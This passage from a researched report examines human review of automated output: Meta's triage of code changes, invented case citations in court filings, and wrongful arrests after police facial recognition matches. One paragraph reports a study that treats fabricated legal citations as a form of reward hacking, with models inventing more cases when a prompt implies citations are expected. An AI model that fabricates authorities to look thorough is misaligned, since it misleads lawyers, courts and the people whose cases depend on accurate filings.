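RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. They caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing human reviewers. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of incidents, which would make those changes more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviewed them. Meta could measure the effect of removing human reviewers by sending them a random sample of eligible changes and comparing the results.

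Meta's experience therefore supports triage more than StrongDM's ban on human review, because riskier changes at Meta still go to a person. It also weakens the case for requiring human review of every change. A reviewer who spends the morning approving deletions of unused code has less attention left for a change to the payment system.

### Planning for review capacity

He and colleagues argue that companies should plan their capacity to review code as carefully as their capacity to write it. The basic calculation is simple. Let N be the number of pull requests a month, s the share that need a careful human review, and t the hours that each such review takes. Let R be the number of reviewers and h the hours a month that each can spend on reviews. Reviewers can keep up only if

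N × s × t ≤ R × h.

Suppose a company has 3,000 pull requests a month and 50 reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a month reviewing them. (The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review.) If each review takes half an hour, the reviewers have just enough time to cover everything. If the volume and the number of reviewers then grow as they did at the company with the doubling target, there will be 9,300 pull requests and 75 reviewers with a total of 2,250 hours. If a careful review still takes half an hour, they can cover 48% of the pull requests. If it takes 45 minutes because the changes are larger, they can cover only 32%. They could still look at everything by spending less than 15 minutes on each pull request, and many of them will probably do that unless management decides otherwise.

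Managers can change any of the five quantities. Hiring raises R, but new reviewers need time to learn the code. Protected working time raises h. Self-review and clear explanations from authors lower t, and triage like Meta's lowers s. A company can also lower N by writing less code. He and colleagues did not measure how much the additional code accomplished, so nobody knows how much of AI's benefit the company would have lost by producing less of it.

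A production target without a review target has the opposite effect. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the faster output but not the decline in human review. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warns that they can do harm as targets, but adds that at Amazon they correlate well with results that matter. Counting reviews would not have helped the company much, because an approval without comments counts as a review.

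He et al. suggest setting targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. If depth is measured by the number of comments, reviewers can meet the target by writing trivial ones. Managers could instead plant a few known faults in test changes and count how many of the faults reviewers catch, provided nobody can merge those changes by accident.

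## Lawyers' duty to verify, and invented case citations in court

Software companies can decide how closely people review their code, but lawyers must check their filings because courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents. Opposing lawyers also have a strong motive to find mistakes. Even so, filings that cite invented court cases have become common since chatbots came into use.

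### How a model invents a case

Lawyers in the United States and England support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. An American citation typically gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year. Language models write by predicting likely next words, and citations are so regular in form that a model can produce a convincing one without drawing on any real case. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which tested a model trained for legal reasoning, gives the example of *Bowers v. Hardy*. The name is close enough to that of a real Supreme Court case, *Bowers v. Hardwick*, to pass a casual read, and a reader would have to search a case database to find out whether the cited case exists.

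Asking an AI system for a legal brief can itself increase fabrication, because the request implies that citations are expected. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that about 18% of legal citations were fabricated when the prompt was neutral. Fabrication increased when the prompt indicated that citations were expected, partly because the models then cited more.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, distinguish five kinds of error.

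- The case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the volume and page to another.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation does not appear in the decision.
- The case is real but does not support the claim.

A database search usually exposes the first two in a minute or so. To find the last, somebody has to read the decision.

Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations for the first two kinds of error. The error rate fell from about 25% with the earliest models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight, but leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Even at a rate of 1.23%, a brief with 40 citations would have a 39% chance of containing at least one error, if errors were independent.

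Legal research tools that search a case database before answering still make errors, though fewer than general-purpose models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of older systems in which such tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models did so on at least 58%.

### Five chances to catch it

An invented case has to get past the filing's author, the lawyer who supervises or signs it, the opponent, the judge's law clerk (an assistant who helps with research) and the judge. If each of them independently caught half of the invented cases, about 3% would get through all five checks. In practice the checks are not independent, because each person may assume someone else has already looked the case up.

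*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first such case to attract wide attention. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. According to Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the lawyer who wrote his briefs was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague signed them without any real check. The first lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, and the briefs cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

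Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings on such filings, records that Mata's lawyers stood by the citations and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the challenge.

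The third of the five checks worked in *Mata*, but at the opponent's expense. Judges can order the offending lawyer to cover that expense. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which a judge awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Those lawyers had already tried to collect the money directly but got what the judge called the "runaround".

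All five checks also depend on reliable case databases. Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an illustration, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, added the opinion's full text and links to its citations, then removed the text within days. Only one other court has cited the fake case since, in a ruling about a lawyer who had relied on AI.

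### What the heads of firms have to do

The English case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* extended the question of responsibility for checking citations from individual lawyers to the people who run their organisations. The claimant's filing cited five fictitious cases, which the solicitors called "cosmetic errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge could not establish whether AI had produced the cases, but he referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs.

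Two senior judges then considered *Ayinde* together with a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client. In their High Court judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), they did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer, but they told heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), courts will ask at future hearings of this kind whether leaders have met these responsibilities.

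A 2026 ruling in Delaware, *Leiske v. Kidd*, suggests how a court might weigh such measures. Brinsa describes the case in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The policy of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. Richard Rollo, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, used an AI search tool to help draft a brief. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. The brief attributed invented quotations to real cases.

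After the opponents complained, the lawyers filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She did not sanction the firm, because she regarded its safeguards as exceptional circumstances. In *Mata*, Castel had found no exceptional circumstances and held the firm jointly responsible.

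The Delaware ruling gives firms a good reason to adopt policies and train their staff. But it gave the firm in that case credit for safeguards that had just failed, and neither a policy nor a training record shows how often lawyers open the cases they cite. A firm could defend itself better by re-checking a random sample of its old briefs every few months and keeping the results.

### What the database can and cannot show

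Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025. It had 206 cases that July, according to NPR (2025), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

Charlotin includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record only a warning. He leaves out mere allegations by one party against another, and he cannot count invented cases that nobody noticed or that a judge handled but did not mention in a decision.

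The count therefore depends on four quantities. Let F be the number of filings prepared with AI, p the share that contain invented material, d the share of those in which somebody notices it, and r the share of those that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. The number of entries is

F × p × d × r.

Nobody knows F, d or r, so nobody can work out p, the rate that matters most, from the database. For example, 100,000 filings with p at 2%, d at 50% and r at 50% would produce 500 entries. If the number of filings then doubled and p fell to 1%, the total would still be 500, although the tools and the checking before filing had together become twice as reliable. If judges got used to the problem and wrote about it half as often, entries would fall by half without any improvement.

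The number of cases also depends on the definition used. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. A British barrister's tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), includes both suspected and confirmed cases and reached 100 in October.

The quarterly figures seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. But the recent figures are incomplete. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 on 10 October. Charlotin had therefore added 150 cases by 23 November, at least 33 of which must date from before the fourth quarter. Court decisions also lag behind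 filings, sometimes by a year or more, so some of the fall may reflect what lawyers did in 2025.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

The $5,000 fine in *Mata*, and the threat of others like it, did not stop lawyers from citing invented cases. By law, the fine could be no larger than needed to deter the lawyers in the case and others like them from doing the same again. Vaquill AI counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Many more lawyers were using AI by then, so the number might have grown even faster without sanctions.

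The expected fine for not checking a brief is small. Vaquill AI found dollar amounts in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and courts catch and fine half of the lawyers responsible, skipping the check costs an average of $75 in fines per brief, much less than most lawyers charge for an hour. This estimate leaves out damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may be the stronger deterrent. It also assumes lawyers weigh the risk, when many probably just trust the tool.

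Some lawyers keep citing invented cases even after a court has caught them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Some courts now go beyond fines, especially if lawyers conceal what happened. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill AI quotes the court as writing that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing. In November, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. But Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics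 Violations* (2026) also lists neglected clients and more than $647,000 in unpaid judgments, so AI was only part of the reason for the suspension.

Rewarding candour is sensible because a prompt and full correction limits the harm to the other side, but the reward doesn't necessarily lead anyone to check before filing. Enforcement is also uneven. In one bankruptcy dispute, the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what he called "an astonishing number" of bad citations (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*).

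Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for this year's decline. He told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the models, but the newest one Liu and colleagues tested was from late 2025, and they found no steady improvement up to then. Better models, heavier sanctions and more careful lawyers all arrived at about the same time, and their effects can't be separated using the database.

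### Disclosure, certification and checking

Courts and firms have tried several rules. The table also includes a proposal to attach copies of cases.

| Rule | What it requires | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The filer states whether they used AI, and sometimes where | Little time, but honest users may attract suspicion | Nobody has to check anything |
| Certification | The filer states that the citations are real and accurate | Little time beyond the check itself | A careless filer can sign it without checking |
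| Existing duties | The signer answers for the filing, whatever tool they used | No extra paperwork | Courts usually enforce them after the harm is done |
| Citation checks within the firm | Somebody opens and reads each cited case | Hours of work for a long brief | Lawyers under pressure may skip or delegate them |
| Attached copies | The filer supplies the text of the cases they cite | Time to find and file the copies | The copies may be fake, or may not support the argument |

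Disclosing AI use is only really useful if few filings involve AI, because a clerk could then check those first. Once most lawyers use AI, nearly every filing will carry the same statement, so it will no longer help clerks choose which to check. A lawyer can also truthfully disclose AI use without having opened any of the cited cases.

Others may not realise they have anything to disclose. A senior English prosecutor cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). In Nebraska, a lawyer who had cited two fictitious cases admitted not checking them sufficiently but denied using AI to write that part of the brief. The state's supreme court did not determine where the cases had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court did not need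 to, because lawyers have to verify their citations whether or not they use AI. A disclosure rule might have missed both incidents, but the ordinary duty to verify citations covers them.

Certification addresses the problem more directly. Since May 2026, Florida's court rules have required filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library reports. Texas has proposed something similar. Such a statement reminds filers to check their citations, and courts can easily punish a false one. But American lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, so the statement adds little for those who take their signature seriously. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and declined to adopt it.

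Only the last two rules in the table make it likely that somebody opens the cases. If it takes two minutes to confirm that a case exists and 15 minutes to read the relevant part, a brief that cites 30 cases would take an hour to check for existence and another seven and a half hours to read. The largest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations. Firms will be tempted to check only that the cases exist, which would not have caught the errors in *Leiske*, since those cases were real.

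Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. All but the smallest of the models tested caught more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. A false flag does less harm here than in most settings, because the lawyer can look up the case and dismiss the flag. The greater danger is that a lawyer will take a clean report as proof that the brief is sound, a form of automation bias.

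Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Shay Elbaum that filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would save the opponent and the clerk a search. The fake opinions in *Mata* show that a copy proves little unless the filer downloaded it from a case database, so a link or reference the court can follow would be safer.

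### When the court makes the mistake

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. The judges explained in letters, which Senator Chuck Grassley released in October, that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity to help with a draft. Both chambers normally reviewed drafts and checked citations, but these two drafts went onto the public record before anyone had finished reviewing them.

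So the usual reviewers never got the chance to find the errors. Lawyers in the two cases noticed them afterwards. Relying on lawyers to catch errors in a ruling is a weaker safeguard than having them check an opponent's brief, because the ruling has already taken effect and the winning side has little reason to complain.

Neals replaced an oral ban on using AI for research and drafting with a written one. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff print the cited cases and attach them to the final version. The printouts are probably the most valuable of these measures, because a missing printout is easy to see, whereas a second reviewer can start approving drafts without really checking them. The printouts would work better still if the staff who publish rulings rejected any draft that lacked them.

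### Litigants without lawyers

Many of the people who file invented cases are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill AI counted, 885 involved people representing themselves. The Guardian reports that most such errors in England also come from people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals. Courts can dismiss these people's claims or order them to pay costs, but cannot suspend them from practice or hold a firm responsible.

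Certification does not help much if the person signing has no good way to check. Morris James (2025) reports a 2025 Delaware case in which a man representing himself insisted he had confirmed all his citations, when some were entirely fabricated. He may have been careless or lying, but he may also have asked a chatbot to confirm them. If neither side has a lawyer, the opponent is also unlikely to catch the error, which leaves the clerk and the judge to catch it.

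Free access to case law would help most. Westlaw and Lexis charge for it, and the free American database CourtListener is incomplete. Canada has a single free service, CanLII, which covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases after 2001. As Liu and colleagues note, a Canadian tribunal could therefore point out that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

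Courts could also run every filing through a citation checker on arrival and give the filer a few days to correct any errors. A person would still have to review the flags. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, it wrongly flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. If a court rejected filings because of such flags alone, it would turn away people who had cited real but obscure cases.

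## Police facial recognition and the rule that a match is only a lead

A detective cannot verify a face recognition match by looking it up, as a lawyer can with a cited case, because the match itself came from looking the suspect up. Comparing the two photographs again does not settle whether they show the same person, since the software selected one for its resemblance to the other. Many police departments therefore treat a match as an investigative lead and require other evidence before an arrest, but officers have often made arrests without it.

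### How a face search works

Police start with a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of photos in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence photos. It then lists the most similar faces, usually in order of similarity. *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (2024) explains that this is a list of candidates, not a positive identification.

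The list has a top entry even if the culprit is not in the database, in which case every entry is wrong. If the culprit is in the database, a stranger may still rank higher when the probe image is dark, blurred or taken from an odd angle. Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like the culprit to pass for them in a poor image. A database of 250,000 mugshots would have about a one in five chance of containing such a person. A database of 49 million photos, the number Criminal Legal News gives for the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, would contain about 49. A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it gives the examiner more lookalikes to rule out.

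Facial recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But *Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) quotes a policing researcher who says nobody has independently tested its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. The most accurate programs now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, though most programs still do worse on some groups.

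### How often people choose the wrong face

The first safeguard is usually a trained examiner who reviews the candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people do this with a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the candidate lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, were 20 percentage points more accurate, which still implies errors on about three lists in ten.

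Daily practice did not seem to help the passport officers, perhaps because they rarely found out when they had chosen the wrong face. A department therefore cannot assume that an officer who has run hundreds of searches is good at judging the results.

A later study, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), asked people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Forensic examiners had a median AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. Averaging the judgements of several examiners who had worked separately raised accuracy further. But judging one pair is a different task from picking a face out of a list of lookalikes chosen by software. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* found that stricter software may also make reviewers' job harder.

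The order of the list can mislead specialists too. The Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to falsely match prints at the top of a computer's list. A police department could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores until the examiner has chosen, much as radiologists in the MASAI trial kept the AI's marks hidden until the end of their reading.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

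In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Most of what is publicly known about the investigation comes from Williams's side of his later lawsuit, as set out in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The city settled without admitting liability.

The store's cameras filmed the thief from above in poor light, with a baseball cap hiding part of his face. In March 2019 Detroit police sent a still to the Michigan State Police, who ran the search. An examiner there picked Williams out of hundreds of photos. The Post reports that she later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern".

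The matching photo came from an expired driving licence. Williams's current licence photo was also on file, but the search had not returned it as a likely match. This should have raised doubts, because if Williams were the thief, the more recent photo would normally look more like him. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that the result was only a lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. It left out the similarity score and the other candidates.

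Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. At least one salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but Bussa failed to get any of the store's staff to look at photos. He turned instead to a security consultant who had only seen the thief on video. She knew the software had found a match, and she held a still from the video while she looked at six photos. She picked Williams while Bussa stood nearby.

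Several people could still have stopped the arrest.

| Who | What they did, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| The detective | Called the match a "hit" in the warrant request and did not mention that the consultant was not an eyewitness |
| The supervisor | Signed the request, although he worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience |
| The prosecutor's office | Authorised the request without receiving the video |
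| The magistrate | Issued the warrant, also without receiving the video |

The last three relied on the detective's description, so their approvals added little independent scrutiny. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still beside his face, and the officers realised he was not the man in it. Nobody had asked where he was at the time of the theft, when he was driving home from work, outside Detroit. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

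### Why the line-up repeated the error

A line-up can test a suspicion that rests on something other than appearance. If police suspect a man because his car was near the store, an eyewitness who picks him out of six photos adds information. But if police suspect him because software searched millions of photos and found his face to be the most like the thief's, he will look familiar to the witness even if he is innocent. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that witnesses will of course pick such a suspect.

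Innocent suspects who look like the culprit can make witness identifications much less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that police have 100 suspects, half of them guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If the innocent suspects do not especially resemble the culprits and witnesses pick them 10% of the time, witnesses would identify 35 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so 1 identification in 8 would be wrong. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick them 60% of the time, witnesses would identify 35 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Almost half of the identifications would be wrong, so an identification would barely raise the chance that a suspect was guilty.

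The line-up in Williams's case was even weaker, because the consultant repeated the examiner's task with less training. She compared Williams's photo with a still from the same video that the software had searched.

A match can also come to look like independent evidence as it passes between offices. Yu and Wessler, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman accused of bank fraud in three Maryland counties. Somebody on an email list of police and private investigators ran the suspect's picture through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. A bank investigator told police in the first county about the software, but then told police in the other two only that the woman had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives there could not tell from this that the recognition came from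 software. Williams had been in Oklahoma when the frauds took place, but she spent six months in jail.

Corroborating evidence is useful only if it can contradict a wrong match. Phone location records, fingerprints and an alibi can do this, because a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been at the scene. Police also have to wait for the results. Yu and Wessler write that officers in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks before receiving DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

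### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and accepted detailed rules, which appear in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Some of the rules were already department policy.

- Police may search only with still images, and only when investigating certain violent crimes or first-degree home invasion. A shop theft does not qualify.
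- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead.
- The report must describe flaws in the probe image and any editing. It must also give the dates of other photos of the same person in the database, which could have exposed the problem with Williams's expired licence.
- Police may not put a person in a photo line-up on the strength of a match alone. They need independent evidence first.
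- The witness must have seen the suspect in person and must not learn about the match. The officer who runs a photo line-up must not know which photo shows the suspect.
- A match and a line-up together do not justify an arrest. Police need further reliable evidence, and two commanding officers must approve in writing.

The city also agreed to audit arrests that followed face searches since 2017 and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

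The ban on combining a match with a line-up is the most valuable of these rules because it removes the main way a false match comes to look confirmed. The sign-off by two examiners is weaker because the rules don't require the second examiner to work without knowing the first one's choice, as the radiologists in Stockholm did.

### What has happened in Detroit since

The clearest change is that Detroit police now rarely run facial recognition searches. The figures for 2020 and 2024 come from BridgeDetroit, a local news site, and those for 2021 and 2023 from Biometric Update. The last figure comes from the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025).

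| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 (to 28 December) | 9 |

The department attributes the fall to the new rules and recorded no violations of them in 2025. The share of searches that led to a possible match also fell, from about 60% in 2020 to one of the nine run in 2025. Nine is a small sample, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Examiners may have become more cautious, or detectives may now submit only difficult cases.

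Neither figure shows whether the remaining leads are more reliable. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest by Detroit police after February 2023, but this is weak evidence too. The city's three known cases came from several years in which police ran hundreds of searches. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would probably have led to no known wrongful arrest even under the old rules. Detroit has reduced the risk mainly by using the software less, so its experience is little guide to whether the same rules would protect people in a city that runs thousands of searches. It is also unclear how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

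### Departments that skipped corroboration

The Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty supplied records of cases that had led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for evidence besides the match. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any other evidence, in most cases against their own policies.

A single arrest without other evidence was enough to put a department among the 15, so this does not mean that two thirds of arrests after a match lacked such evidence. The departments were also not a random sample, and some of the people arrested may have been guilty. But the investigation shows that a written policy often fails to change what officers do. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

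The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, where the local prosecutor said he trusted officers' judgement in identifying suspects. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud, is suing a Florence police detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Osorio showed he had not been at the bank and that prosecutors dropped the charges. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

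The judge has not found the detective liable, and the detective denies wrongdoing. But the judge ruled that the detective does not have automatic immunity at this stage. If other courts agree, officers could be held personally liable for skipping a step that their department's policy already requires, which would probably change their behaviour more than another warning on the report.

### Known wrongful arrests and the unknown total

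By January 2025 the Washington Post knew of eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search. In one case the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque. Even if two people had compared the faces, they would have confirmed the match. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

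Yu and Wessler's list, from 2026, has 14 names. It leaves out Vernau and Osorio. At least seven of the 14 arrests involved a line-up that included the software's match. Three took place after the Post's investigation appeared:

- In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.
- In July 2025 US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).
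- In August 2025 police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess.

These are only the documented cases, and there is no sound estimate of the total. Few departments keep records of their searches, and cases can take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, for example, but she was the fourteenth person added to the list. Like Charlotin's count of invented citations, the list therefore shows neither a trend nor an error rate.

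### The European two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act has a rule that resembles Detroit's first check. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, but not systems that only confirm that a traveller matches their own passport.

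The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these areas. A country could therefore exempt its police and still require two people to confirm a match at a sports stadium, for example.

Even where the rule applies, the reviewers check only whether two faces look alike. Both can make the same mistake, as two radiologists can, because if one trained person misidentifies a face, another is more likely to do so too. In the Williams case, the examiner and the consultant both chose the wrong man. Article 26(10) of the Act is closer to the lead-only rule because it bars police from relying solely on a face search of recorded images to make a decision that harms someone legally.

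Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Biometric Update reports that EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new date for high-risk biometric systems is 2 December 2027.

### Telling the defence

If police skip corroboration, the accused person's lawyer may be the next person with a reason to question the match, but the lawyer has to know there was one. Robert Williams found out about his partly because the officers who questioned him showed him the lead report. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* (2020) called his complaint a rare challenge from someone who had been able to discover the software's role.

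The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* drew on records from more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states over four years. The authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used facial recognition. In January 2025, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. BridgeDetroit reports that New Jersey is among the states that now require police or prosecutors to notify defendants.

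Christopher Gatlin's case shows what a lawyer can do after learning that police used face recognition. Police in the St Louis area arrested him for an assault on a security guard after searching with a picture of a man in a hood and surgical mask. The complaint said only that he "has been identified". His public defender, Brooke Lima, noticed a mention of face recognition in the police report and looked into the system, whose manual called for high-quality images.

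Lima also obtained footage of the line-up. The guard, who had a brain injury and remembered little of the attack, first pointed to another man, and a detective then steered him towards Gatlin. A judge ruled that the identification could not be used, and prosecutors dropped the charges. By then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

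Lima could not have made these arguments with only a notice that police had used the software. The defence also needs the original probe image, any edited version, the other candidates and their scores. If the second candidate scored almost as high as the defendant, that would show how little the match proves. Detroit's reports disclose the image, its flaws and the number of candidates, but the rules do not require the other candidates' photos or scores. The reports go to the prosecutor, so the defence depends on the prosecutor to pass them on.

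Philip Mayor, an ACLU lawyer who represented Robert Williams, told Insurance Journal (2024) that people whom police charge after a face search and a line-up "often face significant pressure to plead guilty", especially if they have a criminal record. Once they plead guilty, nobody examines the match, and a false one is recorded as a solved case. To help these defendants, a disclosure rule would have to require prosecutors to reveal the search before offering a plea deal, not just before trial.

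## What decides whether a person catches the machine's error

In almost every setting so far, somebody had the chance to reject a wrong output. Hotline staff in Allegheny County often rejected them, but the people who reviewed the face match with Robert Williams accepted it. The two cases differ in too many ways to show why. Experiments can change one condition at a time, such as whether people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, but most use simplified tasks with no real consequences.

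### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of them tested a human check on the AI.

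The researchers express differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

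| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

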